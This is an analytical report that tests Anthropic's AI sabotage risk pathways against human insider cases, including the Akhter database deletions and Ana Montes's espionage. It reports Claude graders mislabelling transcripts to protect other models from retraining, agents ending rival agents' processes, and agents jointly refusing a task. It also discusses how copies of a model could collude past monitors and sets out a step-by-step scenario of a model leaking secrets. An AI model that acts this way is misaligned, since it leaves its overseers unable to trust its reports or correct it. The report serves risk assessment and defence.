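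Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. During a hearing that day, the brothers asked to speak to each other, and afterwards both signed plea agreements. The judge accepted Muneeb's plea first. When the judge asked Sohaib whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, Sohaib answered "no" and withdrew.

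Sohaib had also signed a statement of facts. He later argued that he had felt under pressure, but in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia found no sign that he had signed involuntarily. The judge allowed prosecutors to use the statement at his trial, with references to the plea removed. On 7 May, a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal possession of firearms and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. He had also been charged with witness tampering in the firearms matter, but the Justice Department did not list that charge among the convictions it announced.

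| Alleged act | Who did it, according to prosecutors | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the EEOC complainant's password | Sohaib, at Muneeb's request | Proved by Sohaib's conviction |
| Agreeing to commit computer fraud | Both | Proved against Sohaib; not in Muneeb's announced plea |
| Deleting the DHS database | Muneeb | Apparently covered by his plea |
| Deleting about 95 other databases | Muneeb in the indictment, "the brothers" in the later announcement | Presented at Sohaib's trial, but no announced conviction depends on the number |
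| Taking EEOC files | Muneeb | Apparently covered by his plea |
| Taking tax agency records | Muneeb | Alleged; not in his announced plea |
| Using stolen passwords to get into people's travel and bank accounts | Muneeb | Largely covered by his plea to wire fraud |
| Wiping the laptops | An unnamed co-conspirator | Alleged |

The Justice Department has not specified which computer fraud counts Muneeb admitted. They are probably the two he was indicted on besides the conspiracy charge, one for damaging the DHS database and one for obtaining EEOC information.

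A judge was due to sentence Sohaib on 9 September, but in July the Justice Department listed a sentencing hearing for 16 December without saying which brother it was for. Neither brother's sentence appears to have been announced by early December.

### What the second brother added

Muneeb could probably have deleted every database without Sohaib, who could not log in. That afternoon, Sohaib is known only to have warned about a raid and reminded Muneeb about evidence at the other house. His help with the EEOC complainant's password was more practical, but Muneeb may have had another way to get it. Prosecutors say Muneeb copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network, including the complainant's.

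The second insider helped mainly because Opexus had two accounts to close and missed one. If an employer has a 5% chance of failing to close any given account on time, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of two accounts stays open is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With ten accounts, it is about 40%. An AI developer withdrawing a misbehaving model has the same problem on a larger scale, because it may have to cut off hundreds of running copies, and one that keeps its access could be enough to cause harm.

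A partner can also help an insider get around rules that require colleagues to check each other. If Opexus had required a second employee to approve every deletion, the rule would have stopped Muneeb that afternoon, because Sohaib's account was closed. It might not have stopped them a week earlier, when one brother could have approved the other's request.

But having an accomplice also created risks. Prosecutors quote the brothers' conversation about the raid as evidence of the conspiracy, and a man working alone would not have had that conversation. Muneeb lost his job when Opexus discovered his brother's record, although his own record was at least as serious.

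### How often saboteurs have accomplices

The American study by Keeney and colleagues suggests that accomplices are rare, since other people were involved in only about two of its 49 incidents (about 4%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. This interval accounts for chance, but not for undetected pairs or the study's exclusion of incidents motivated mainly by money.

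The exclusion of financial cases probably matters a lot. Tipton needed other people because he could not safely collect a lottery prize himself, whereas someone who wants to delete a database out of anger needs no help. Bhrigu, Tian, Dookhan, Tinley and Lu all seem to have acted alone. These cases were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate how often insiders act alone, but they show how much harm one insider can do.

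A lone saboteur who looks for an accomplice risks being reported by the first person he asks. The Akhters had already committed crimes together, so each had good reason to trust the other. Few colleagues have that kind of history, which may be why collusion is uncommon among people. That rarity is a poor reason to expect copies of an AI model to collude rarely, since they would not have to search for someone who shared their aims.

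### Coding the case twice

Anthropic's list may omit two features of this case: collusion, and open destruction by someone who no longer expects to keep the job.

| What to record | Opexus |
|---|---|
| What the insiders altered | They deleted databases and, prosecutors say, event logs |
| The trusted role | Employees of a government software contractor |
| How long it lasted | About an hour for the deletions; the misuse of passwords began earlier |
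| How many people took part | Two |
| The trigger | Dismissal |
| How it came to light | Not stated in the indictment |
| Closest pathway | Targeted sabotage of safety research |
| Verdict on collusion | No fit |
| Verdict on open destruction | No fit |

The verdict on collusion should not count heavily against Anthropic. Its pathways mostly describe what a model might damage or bring about, and two insiders can poison training data or plant a backdoor just as one can. A separate pathway for collusion would therefore overlap with all eight. American law treats conspiracy as a separate crime mainly so that prosecutors can act against an agreement whether or not the plan succeeds, and a list of routes to catastrophe has a different purpose.

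Collusion affects how well the safeguards work, and the effect varies by pathway. It greatly weakens a safeguard in which one AI model reviews another's code, but has little effect on a limit on what any account can delete. Anthropic already rates each pathway for frequency and complexity. It could also rate how much each safeguard depends on insiders not cooperating, which would address collusion better than adding a ninth pathway.

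The deletions are better evidence of an omission in the taxonomy. The closest pathway is targeted sabotage of safety research, because Muneeb's acts were blatant and of only a few kinds. However, a coder would have to treat an agency's records as if they were a research project, which is a different kind of target. Many of the databases held sensitive investigative files and public requests for government documents. Losing them could have affected government decisions, but nobody has suggested that the brothers were trying to steer any decision, so the pathway on decision sabotage does not fit either.

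The stolen files do not change this conclusion. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* includes a pathway for leaks that sabotage the developer, but Muneeb kept the passwords for his own use rather than publishing them.

Open destruction around the time of a dismissal is also close to the typical case in the American study. Such attacks are easy to notice, so they are probably overrepresented in the records. Even so, Anthropic's list has no clear place for one of the best-documented forms of human sabotage. Lu's kill switch at Eaton falls into much the same gap, although the damage there happened because his account was closed, while the damage at Opexus was possible because an account was left open.

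The brothers still feared being caught. Sohaib expected a raid, and Muneeb tried to clear the logs. But they had given up hope of hiding the damage, since nobody could overlook 96 missing databases. Unlike Dookhan and Tinley, who had to keep their employers' trust to continue, the Akhters had already lost their employer's trust.

This change in incentives is a problem for safeguards that rely on discovering misconduct. According to thezvi's summary, one of Anthropic's arguments in August was that a model would have to think at length about a catastrophic act before succeeding even once, and so would probably be caught on some earlier occasion. That argument might hold for a patient saboteur, but it is weaker for a model that turns destructive only when it learns it will be shut down, because there may be no earlier occasion. Muneeb, by comparison, deleted his first database about six minutes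 after losing his job.

Monitoring would have to be fast as well as accurate. thezvi also points out that Anthropic unintentionally gave models internet access in 141,006 runs of an evaluation and noticed only during a later review. Three of those runs led to the hacking of real websites. Such a review can improve the next evaluation, but it comes too late to prevent the loss of a database.

Deletion is also one of the easier kinds of sabotage to repair. Opexus says it helped its customers restore their data, though it has not said how much they recovered. An AI developer with protected backups could probably recover from a similar attack, so open destruction seems less likely to cause a catastrophe than a subtle fault in safety research. The danger would be greater if a model also destroyed the backups, or disabled the systems that monitor other models while it did something worse.

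### Claude agents that cooperated and fought

Anthropic's August risk report includes two episodes in which AI agents affected each other's behaviour. In one, agents ended the processes of rival agents. In the other, agents spread doubts about a task through a shared notebook until all of them refused to do it.

Ending a rival's process is closer to the opposite of collusion. It resembles what Tian admits doing at ByteDance, where he used a program to stop another intern's jobs. An agent may do this without a grudge, because the rival is using resources it could use or getting in the way of its task. The episode is mildly reassuring about collusion, because it shows that agents do not automatically side with each other. But a developer would be unwise to rely on this, since agents that compete over one task may still cooperate on another.

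The notebook episode did involve agents acting together. Internet Info Agency's *Anthropic Risk Report Reveals Claude Agents Evading Oversight, Deceiving, and Attacking Peers* (2026) reports that it happened in an experiment where the agents were allowed to act autonomously, and that it began when one agent expressed discomfort about evading safety measures. If that was the objection, many people would want the other agents to listen.

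A joint refusal is not sabotage if the agents make it openly, as they apparently did. Staff can see that the work has stopped and can give it to someone else. It would have been harmful collusion if the agents had agreed in the notebook to pretend to do the task or to do it badly.

The episode weakens Anthropic's February argument that copies of Claude would struggle to spread a complex plan unnoticed. A doubt is much simpler than a plan and can spread easily through a shared notebook. Staff could still have found it by reading the notebook, but only before the last agent changed its mind.

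### Copies, different models and people

Muneeb had to ask his brother for the password, and Sohaib could have said no. Copies of one model might not need to communicate, because two copies with the same preferences may make the same choice independently, which would leave no messages for a monitor to find. The Claude graders seem to have chosen independently in this way when they mislabelled transcripts to protect other models from retraining.

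This makes a copy a poor choice as a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers would each approve a harmful change 10% of the time. Both would approve it 1% of the time if their judgements were independent, but 10% of the time if they were copies that always judged alike, in which case the second review would add nothing. Real copies will fall between these two rates, because they may see different context or respond differently by chance.

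Copies can also cause harm together without a misaligned aim. thezvi relays a point from Nate Soares, a researcher who warns about advanced AI, that a model could be careless when setting up many subordinate agents. Under Anthropic's August definition, that carelessness would count as a failure of ability, even if the agents then behaved badly.

Different models have less in common, so a developer has better reason to use one to check another. To collude, they would usually need to communicate, which would leave evidence. They are still not fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same text and may reward similar behaviour. Even without any agreement, a model from another company might decline to report misconduct it approved of.

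Cooperation between a model and a person is the hardest form to place in Anthropic's scheme. Muneeb's questions to the AI tool do not amount to collusion, because nothing suggests that the tool was pursuing an aim with him, and administrators also have innocent reasons to clear logs. However, an employee and a model could help each other. The model might write code that the employee could not, and the employee might approve a change that the model could not approve itself.

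As quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic…*, Anthropic's August definition covers a model that acts "autonomously". It would probably include a misaligned model that tricked an employee into helping and exclude an employee who directed a compliant model, which developers usually treat as misuse. If the employee and the model both wanted the damage and contributed to it, neither the misalignment assessment nor the misuse assessment would clearly cover the case, and each team could reasonably assume that the other was responsible for it.

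## Ana Montes and the corruption of intelligence advice

Ana Montes was the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the Pentagon, and for 16 years she was also an agent of Cuban intelligence. She is known to have passed secrets to Cuba, but people still dispute whether she also slanted what American officials read about the country. The public record doesn't settle the question, even though investigators caught her and questioned her at length. In the Opexus case, by contrast, the damage was obvious.

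### The secrets she passed on

The fullest official account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), declassified but heavily redacted. In 1984, Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University. A fellow student, who seems to have known she opposed American policy in Latin America, introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer, and she agreed to help. She secretly visited Cuba in March 1985 and joined the DIA that September.

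Montes's lawyer told prosecutors that the Cubans had steered her towards the DIA and helped with her application, but Montes denied that they had directed her. Either way, she was already working for Cuba when she joined the agency, which makes her one of the rare deliberate infiltrators.

Montes took no secret documents out of the office. She memorised what she read and met her handlers every two or three weeks, usually in restaurants near Washington's Metro stations. She believed the DIA could trace her computer searches, so she looked up only subjects she could justify by her job. She acted out of conviction and said she would have refused a salary from the Cubans. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. In March 2002 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage, and a judge sentenced her to 25 years in prison.

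Michelle Van Cleave was in charge of coordinating American counterintelligence when the government completed its damage assessment of the Montes case. She testified that Montes had compromised "virtually everything" the United States knew about Cuba and how it operated there (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Cuba's Global Network of Terrorism, Intelligence, and Warfare*, hearing transcript, 2012).

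The consequences of particular disclosures are less certain. According to Kilroy, a political scientist and former Army intelligence officer, Montes named a covert American officer working in Cuba. Investigators suspect that she described the defences of a Salvadoran army base before guerrillas attacked it, but she never admitted this. The Center for a Free Cuba, which campaigns against the Cuban government, links information she passed on in 1987 to the deaths of 65 Salvadoran soldiers and at least one American.

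### The dispute over her influence

Van Cleave also testified that Montes had influenced intelligence estimates through conversations with colleagues. Van Cleave's claim deserves weight because her office produced the damage assessment, but the assessment is secret and she gave no example in her spoken testimony. Peters argued in *“True Believer” Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* that the full story of the betrayal would remain untold until the government declassified it or someone wrote a better book.

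Montes told her interrogators that she had not slanted her reports, according to The Washington Times (2003). A senior DIA official told the newspaper that investigators were checking every product she had helped to write. Her plea agreement required her to tell the truth and take polygraph tests, which gave her some reason to be honest, but she had already passed a polygraph while she was a spy.

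Montes had the opportunity to slant her advice, because she briefed senior officials and represented the DIA at meetings with other agencies. She also had a motive, because she feared that the United States would invade Cuba. But she had a reason to be careful, since she could have lost the access that made her useful to the Cubans if her bias had been obvious. She said she tried never to write anything that the available intelligence did not support. That would have prevented her from inventing facts, but an analyst can also mislead people by choosing which true facts to emphasise.

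The argument about her influence centres on a 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency report, *The Cuban Threat to U.S. National Security*. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to assess the threat from Cuba in 1997, and the report concluded that the conventional military threat was "negligible". The end of Soviet subsidies had forced Cuba to cut the size and budget of its armed forces by about half. Cuba had no working submarines and probably fewer than two dozen usable MiG fighters.

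Bolton (2002), then a senior State Department official, called the assessment "unbalanced" in his speech *Beyond the Axis of Evil*. He blamed Cuban espionage and said Montes had "a hand in drafting" it. Americas Quarterly's *The Spies Nobody Knows* goes further and says she prepared it. She cannot have controlled all of it, because the DIA coordinated the text with the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the State Department's intelligence bureau and the regional military command. But if Van Cleave is right, Montes may already have influenced some of the people who reviewed it.

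Bolton's criticism was itself selective. He quoted the assessment's conclusion that some Cuban activities could endanger American citizens, but left out its statement that these activities "would be detrimental to U.S. interests". He praised Defense Secretary William Cohen for raising the possibility of biological weapons in a covering letter, although the assessment already said that Cuba's biotechnology industry could produce biological agents. An analyst trying to make Cuba look harmless would presumably have left that out if her colleagues had allowed it.

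The assessment also did not stop Cohen from taking a harsher view. In the Department of Defense's *Text of Transmittal Letter* (1998), he accepted that the conventional threat had declined but said he remained concerned about Cuban spying, biological agents and the risk that Cuba would miscalculate.

Later evidence supports the assessment more than it supports Bolton's criticism. Bolton said in the same speech that the United States believed Cuba had at least a limited research effort on offensive biological weapons. Senators later examined his use of the intelligence behind that claim, according to the Arms Control Association. Peters reports that in 2005 American intelligence agencies unanimously found it "unclear" whether Cuba had such an effort or had ever had one.

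None of this proves that Montes was honest, because an analyst who wants to reassure officials about Cuba can do so easily when the evidence is mostly reassuring. But if the other agencies would have reached the same conclusion without her, she had little effect on it, whatever she intended.

Her involvement also damaged the assessment's reputation. When a member of Congress quoted it years later in a letter to President Obama, Americas Quarterly called the assessment "discredited". As with the Massachusetts drug tests, people had reason to doubt the insider's sound work as well as anything she had corrupted.

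### Why slanted advice is hard to prove

One of Montes's colleagues suspected her of trying to influence opinion. On 24 February 1996, Cuban jets shot down two unarmed American planes flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group, and killed four people. The day before, Montes had arranged for government officials to meet representatives of a think tank that organised visits to Cuba. Soon after the attack, someone from the think tank told the press that the American government shared the blame. The colleague thought Cuban intelligence had orchestrated these events with help from Montes, and he reported her in April.

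A DIA investigator interviewed Montes and others who knew about the meeting. Their accounts supported hers, and he could not confirm the allegation. The colleague was right to distrust her, but nobody has publicly shown that the meeting was part of a Cuban operation. Experts on a country often meet outside groups, so the meeting itself was not suspicious.

Montes's opinions did not give her away either. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, many colleagues knew her views on Cuba, but apparently none considered them extreme enough to worry about. She was also good at her job and received one of the highest awards in American intelligence. A supervisor who knew her politics leaned left never questioned her loyalty.

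An investigator who suspects such an analyst needs to know what she would have written if she had been honest. Suppose that her honest reading of ambiguous evidence would be reassuring about Cuba 70% of the time, and that if she were slanting her work the figure would be 75%. The investigator begins by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, then checks 100 separate judgements and finds that 75 are reassuring. The likelihood of this record if she is slanting, divided by its likelihood if she is honest, is:

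(0.75 ÷ 0.70)⁷⁵ × (0.25 ÷ 0.30)²⁵ ≈ 1.85

This raises the probability only from 50% to about 65% that she is slanting her work. In practice, the investigator would not know the 70% figure. If he used the office average instead, say 50%, an honest analyst with the same opinions would look guilty too.

A heavier slant would be easier to detect, so an insider who wants to stay hidden has to limit how much she slants her advice. But even a slight slant could affect a decision when officials are almost evenly divided. Investigators could also compare what an analyst read with what she left out of her reports, but honest experts omit facts too, and may disagree about which ones matter.

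Montes's arrest resulted from a counterintelligence search for an unidentified Cuban agent, not from her reports. A tip from a DIA analyst helped the FBI connect the search to her. One official told the Inspector General's team that investigators had caught her only because "we got lucky".

### A direct fit that depends on disputed facts

| What to record | Defense Intelligence Agency |
|---|---|
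| What the insider altered | Possibly the slant of intelligence advice on Cuba |
| The trusted role | Senior intelligence analyst |
| How long it lasted | 16 years of spying; any slanting is unproven |
| How many people took part | One known insider at the DIA, with Cuban handlers outside |
| The trigger | Anger at American policy in Central America, then recruitment |
| How it came to light | A search for an unidentified Cuban agent |
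| Closest pathway | Decision sabotage in major governments |
| Verdict on slanted advice | Direct fit, if it happened |
| Verdict on passing secrets | No fit |

If Montes did slant her advice, hers is the only human case in the set that fits a pathway directly. A coder would only need to replace "model" with "analyst" in Anthropic's description of decision sabotage. Her wish to protect Cuba counts as her own interest, even though the Cuban government shared it.

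The well-established part of Montes's conduct, passing secrets to a foreign government, is espionage, which fits none of the eight pathways. Anthropic removed the closest entry, on leaks, from its list in February. The case is therefore good evidence that the list omits disclosure, but weaker evidence that it describes decision sabotage correctly.

Anthropic's account of the mechanism, in which a model would likely need many interactions with decision-makers and their advisers, is plausible. It matches Montes's years of writing reports and giving briefings. But some moments mattered much more than others. After Cuba shot down the planes, she spent about two weeks advising a Joint Staff task force on the crisis, and the 1998 assessment went directly to Congress.

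Anthropic considers its models' apparent lack of bad goals "largely sufficient" to rule out the risk because it believes the pathway needs frequent action in many contexts. If a few well-timed acts could be enough, a model that misbehaved only occasionally would be more dangerous than this reasoning suggests. Requiring several agencies to agree on an assessment offers some protection, but less if they all consult the same model.

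The Montes case supports Anthropic's rating of monitoring as weak. The company still hopes that a government would notice "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations", but an expert's slanted advice may be neither. Investigators had nothing comparable to a model's written reasoning for Montes. Such reasoning could make detection more likely, as long as someone reads it and it reflects the model's real motives.

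The restriction to major governments is harder to defend. Suppose an AI company's board must decide whether to release a powerful model, and another model summarises the safety tests for the board. Every sentence of the summary could be accurate while the summary as a whole plays down the most worrying result. The pathways on safety research cover tampering with the tests, but this case involves a one-sided summary of honest tests. It fits the decision pathway only loosely, because a coder has to change the setting from a government to a company. The omission matters because a mistaken release could contribute to a catastrophe.

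Many regulators are part of a government, so the pathway may already cover them. It does not cover a hospital committee that chooses drugs. Bad advice to such a committee could harm many patients without causing the kind of catastrophe that concerns Anthropic. The pathway would be better defined by the stakes of the decision than by the type of institution that makes it.

### How much governments now rely on AI

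Anthropic's February argument also relied on governments using its models in limited ways. Anthropic rated this as a moderate mitigating factor because governments, and legislatures in particular, tend to adopt new technology cautiously. It said the assessment would come into doubt if there were credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed was relying on any language model enough for it to heavily influence high-stakes decisions.

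Military use has since grown quickly. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from the AI testing group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, collect examples from the United States:

- The Pentagon has put AI models on classified networks.
- GenAI.mil, its AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users.
- Staff can use the platform to build AI agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.
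- The Congressional Research Service reports that defence and security agencies use AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.
- The NSA reportedly uses AI models that are not on general release, mainly to look for security weaknesses.
- The armed forces reportedly use systems containing AI to identify and prioritise targets during live operations.

These examples do not quite meet Anthropic's condition. A platform can have a million users who mostly use it to edit emails, and the memo doesn't record how often an AI summary changes a commander's decision. The reports on targeting refer to "AI-embedded systems", which may not be language models. But Montes did intelligence analysis, and a model that determines which reports an analyst reads first could influence a decision without recommending anything. "Restricted" no longer seems a safe description of American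 military use, even if it still applies to legislatures.

The memo mentions Montes as an example of an insider with access to secrets. Its examples of harm from misaligned models include leaks, blackmail, sabotage of systems and self-exfiltration, but not slanted advice, which in her case is harder to prove than the leaks.

Anthropic has little evidence about how its models behave in government. Its view that they would behave much as they do elsewhere rested on "a few very lightweight assessments". It also tested Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 adjusted to refuse fewer requests in classified work. The model showed little or no change on measures of deception and sabotage, though it cooperated more often with requests that would normally count as misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that its limited view of government use makes realistic testing difficult. It is particularly concerned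 about missing hidden behaviour that an adversary had planted in a model, which would be the closest AI equivalent of Cuba recruiting Montes.

Unlike the people who investigated Montes, testers can give a model the same intelligence file hundreds of times and change a single detail, such as whether a reassuring conclusion would get the model more access. If the model's conclusions shifted with that detail, testers would have evidence of slant without having to decide what an honest expert would have written. Lynch and colleagues used a similar method when they reversed the consequences of a grader's labels.

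The method works only if testers think of the right detail to change and the model doesn't recognise the test. Officials would also need to test the version they use, with the instructions and documents it normally receives. On a classified network, the government would probably have to do much of this testing itself.

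## What the categories include, stretch and omit

The Montes case brings the number of human cases to nine. The table below checks AI categories against human sabotage, so it leaves out the AI agent in the UK AISI test.

| Case | Tactic | Role abused | Duration | Insiders | Discovery | Nearest pathway | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Spoiled a colleague's experiments | Postdoctoral researcher | Several months | One | Video footage, then a confession | Targeted sabotage of safety research | Loose fit |
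| ByteDance | Interfered with colleagues' model training | Research intern | Ten days to about five months (disputed) | One | Colleagues say they caught him | Targeted sabotage of safety research | Loose fit |
| Massachusetts | Invented and altered drug test results | Chemist | Two to three years | One | Missing transfer records, then colleagues' reports | Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Loose fit |
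| Siemens | Planted faults, then repaired them | Contract programmer | About two years | One | Staff opened the spreadsheets in his absence | Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Loose fit |
| Eaton | Planted crashing code and a kill switch | Software developer | 2018 to September 2019 | One | The company investigated a server crash | Code backdoors for later models | No fit |
| XZ Utils | Hid a backdoor in shared software | Maintainer | Nearly 28 months, mostly spent earning trust | Unknown | An engineer investigated slow logins | Code backdoors for later models | Loose fit |
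| Hot Lotto | Made winning numbers predictable | Programmer who serviced the machines | 2005 to 2011 | One, with outside accomplices | Failed attempts to claim a prize | Code backdoors for later models | Loose fit |
| Opexus | Deleted databases | Employees of a software contractor | About an hour | Two | Not stated | Targeted sabotage of safety research | No fit for collusion; no fit for open destruction |
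| Defense Intelligence Agency | Passed on secrets, possibly slanted advice | Senior analyst | 16 years | One, with foreign handlers | A search for an unidentified agent | Decision sabotage in major governments | Direct fit for slanted advice, if it happened; no fit for secrets |

Two of the cases have two verdicts each, so there are 11 verdicts in all. Six are loose fits, four are no fit and one is a direct fit. The direct fit depends on whether Montes slanted her advice.

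Of the cases rated a loose fit, ByteDance comes closest to a direct fit. The company trains large AI models, so Anthropic's pathway on other AI developers may already cover the setting, and that pathway's title mentions R&D in general. A loose fit is the more cautious reading because the pathway mostly refers back to earlier ones, and the two earlier pathways that deal with experiments are about safety research. Rating ByteDance a direct fit would change the totals to two direct fits and five loose ones.

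Routine review of the insider's work did not expose the sabotage in any of the eight cases where the record shows how it was discovered. Managers reviewed a month of Dookhan's paperwork and a laboratory certified the lottery software, but neither check uncovered the fraud. Most of the insiders worked alone inside the organisation, although Tipton and Montes had help from outside.

Anthropic's list describes insiders who still need the organisation's trust fairly well, but it describes departing insiders badly. Dookhan, Tinley, Tipton and Jia Tan needed that trust to continue, and their cases all fit a pathway at least loosely. The cases of Lu, who prepared for the day he lost his access, and the Akhters, who acted just after losing their jobs, do not fit any pathway.

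### Why some cases fit badly

All six loose fits required rewording a category to replace AI safety research, or Anthropic's own software, with some other kind of work. XZ Utils and the lottery also needed a different beneficiary. The fits are therefore loose mainly because Anthropic deliberately limited its list to catastrophic risk, and mostly to its own use of its models. One reason is that it expects goals such as self-preservation to be most prominent in models that work inside the company, where large amounts of computing power are also within reach. None of this applies to a drug laboratory, so it was reasonable to leave drug laboratories out.

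Anthropic organised the list by outcome, which explains some other absences. It describes the pathways as "intermediate unwanted outcomes", which are not catastrophes themselves but could create the conditions for one. Some of the names also describe a method, such as planting a backdoor. Collusion and the abuse of a maintenance role are purely methods, and either could lead to almost any outcome on the list. Omitting them is a fault only if they lead to a harm that the list does not cover, or if they defeat the safeguards.

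The categories' main gap on slow data corruption is in ordinary operating records, which is mostly a matter of scope. Some of those records still matter in a catastrophe because Anthropic's safeguards depend on them. In February, a Claude model checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude made for more than 90% of employees and flagged about 10,000 possible problems a week. A second Claude model discarded common false alarms and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

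Anthropic had tested the model that raised the flags but not the filter. A filter that kept dismissing real problems would corrupt a safety record much as Dookhan did, and the researcher would see only a week with few flags. The diffuse sandbagging pathway covers this only if monitoring counts as research.

Maintenance roles were central to the Siemens, XZ Utils and lottery cases. Each case loosely fits one of the listed pathways, so the list lacks a separate maintenance category mainly because it is organised by outcome. Official definitions for human insiders do mention maintenance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, defines "virtual sabotage" to include "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures" and deleting code to stop normal operations.

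Anthropic comes closest to this when it considers that a model might give engineers an innocent explanation for suspicious code, or persuade them that odd results are not worth investigating. Jia Tan similarly explained away the memory errors that the backdoor caused. Anthropic treats such persuasion as a secondary factor, but it is likely to work much better when it comes from whoever is responsible for explaining the fault.

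Collusion also belongs in the assessment of safeguards, as the Akhter case suggested. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gives an example in his personal notes, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*. In his example, a fictional AI company uses a model to run safety experiments and then to check them. The model recognises its own work and lets its errors through. Anthropic's list already includes the harm, sabotaged safety research, but the collusion matters because it makes the check useless.

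The categories omit damage triggered by removal, and neither their scope nor their organisation explains why. An AI developer could suffer both a kill switch like Lu's and deletions like the Akhters', and Anthropic expects self-preservation to be most prominent there. Losing important systems, or being unable to withdraw a model safely, is an outcome as well as a method.

This gap matters because Anthropic's safety argument relies on withdrawing a model as a remedy. The company expects that a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to remove a model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. It also thinks that most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible. Anthropic lists 13 assumptions whose failure would put its February assessment in doubt, but the list does not include the assumption that staff can withdraw a model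 without serious disruption.

Existing safeguards might still catch a kill switch. People review changes to Anthropic's shared code, and a Claude model compares what a change is supposed to do with what it actually does. Lu's code would probably fail that test. But research code gets less consistent review, and most employees automatically approve Claude's code changes in their own sessions. A kill switch would therefore be easier to hide in a research tool than in the company's main infrastructure.

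Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) includes the most dangerous form of open destruction, in which an AI agent deletes a critical asset and every means of recovering it.

Anthropic's list reasonably leaves out most harm to third parties, such as the defendants in Massachusetts. The exception is harm to a third party that supplies the AI developer, as the XZ Utils maintainers might. Anthropic's automatic monitors do not cover customers' use of Claude, so the company would depend on others to notice if a customer's model sabotaged software that Anthropic later installed.

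Disclosure was not part of the original hypothesis, but Montes's spying is a reason to consider it. Restoring the leak pathway from 2025 would not be enough to cover her, because that pathway was about the AI developer's own secrets. Hubinger describes a way in which leaked government secrets could contribute to a catastrophe:

1. A misaligned model working for the US government wants China to gain an advantage, because it expects China to give misaligned models more power.
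2. It pretends that it cannot finish a task without secret information, and an employee provides it.
3. It hides the information in a message to another copy of itself, which has internet access.
4. That copy posts the information where copies outside the government are likely to look.
5. One of them passes it to a model working inside the Chinese government.

The plan is speculative, and several copies would have to carry out their roles without a mistake. But Hubinger offers it as one of his two main examples of catastrophic sabotage, so there is no obvious reason to exclude it from a list limited to catastrophe.

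### Pathways with little human precedent

Human cases cannot test everything on Anthropic's list. Four of the eight pathways are not the closest match for any case in the table: poisoned training data, self-exfiltration, rogue internal deployment and sabotage at other AI developers. The last differs only in setting, and the ByteDance case is arguably an example. The other three involve things a person can't do, or can do only in a much weaker form.

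Pistillo and colleagues suggest that self-exfiltration could count as theft or unauthorised disclosure, by analogy with employees who steal documents. Those labels describe the taking but omit the unusual fact that the model is both the thief and the stolen property. A human spy who defects has to leave the job, whereas a model could keep working for its developer while a copy operated elsewhere.

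Rogue internal deployment has a partial precedent in the hidden accounts that many American saboteurs created before leaving their jobs. A hidden account lets a former employee back in, whereas a rogue deployment would add an AI worker that could operate continuously and that nobody knew to supervise.

People also try to shape their successors, for example by choosing or training them, but a new employee already has opinions and may ignore what their predecessor said. A model that writes training data for its successor could have more influence, because training gives the successor its dispositions.

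The evidence for these three pathways has to come from AI systems. In simulations, Claude graders mislabelled transcripts to protect other models from retraining, and Pistillo and colleagues list self-exfiltration and self-replication among the behaviours researchers have seen in early forms. Anthropic was right to go beyond human cases, because a list built only from those cases would probably have missed all three pathways.

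### A fictional company checked against British guidance

The closest published comparison used general guidance on insiders instead of individual cases. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagined a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products.

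The researchers drafted a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It aims to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of more than $10 million. The draft divides this allowance among three causes:

- human malice: 1 in 20,000
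- mistakes without malice or scheming: 1 in 40,000
- scheming by the agent, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal RobotCorp did not intend: 1 in 40,000

The draft develops an argument only about scheming. It leaves malice and mistakes to separate safety cases, which the researchers did not write.

Barrett and colleagues then compared the draft with guidance from NPSA, the British security agency. The two agreed that sabotage is an important risk, and the draft treats it as a central concern. But several things in the guidance had little or no place in the draft:

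- disclosure of the company's commercial secrets
- an agent's harmful influence over employees, including helping a malicious employee become more skilled
- an agent helping another malicious party get into the company's systems or data
- motivation, which NPSA considers necessary for harmful behaviour, along with capability and opportunity

RobotCorp's draft covers little about motivation because it assumes the agent is misaligned and evaluates whether the controls would work anyway. This is a more cautious starting point than Anthropic's, which relies heavily on evidence that its models have no dangerous goals. The other omissions are harder to defend, and the researchers acknowledge that in a real project, leaving misuse to another safety case might mean the engineers had focused on the wrong risks.

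The draft's three allowances add up to 1 in 10,000 only if every harm belongs to exactly one cause, so the draft assigns mixed cases, where an employee and an agent cause harm together, to whichever cause is dominant. If the employee's malice is dominant, the harm counts against an allowance that no argument yet supports. Barrett and colleagues have not tested their rule on mixed cases. Anthropic's separation of misalignment from misuse has a similar problem with them.

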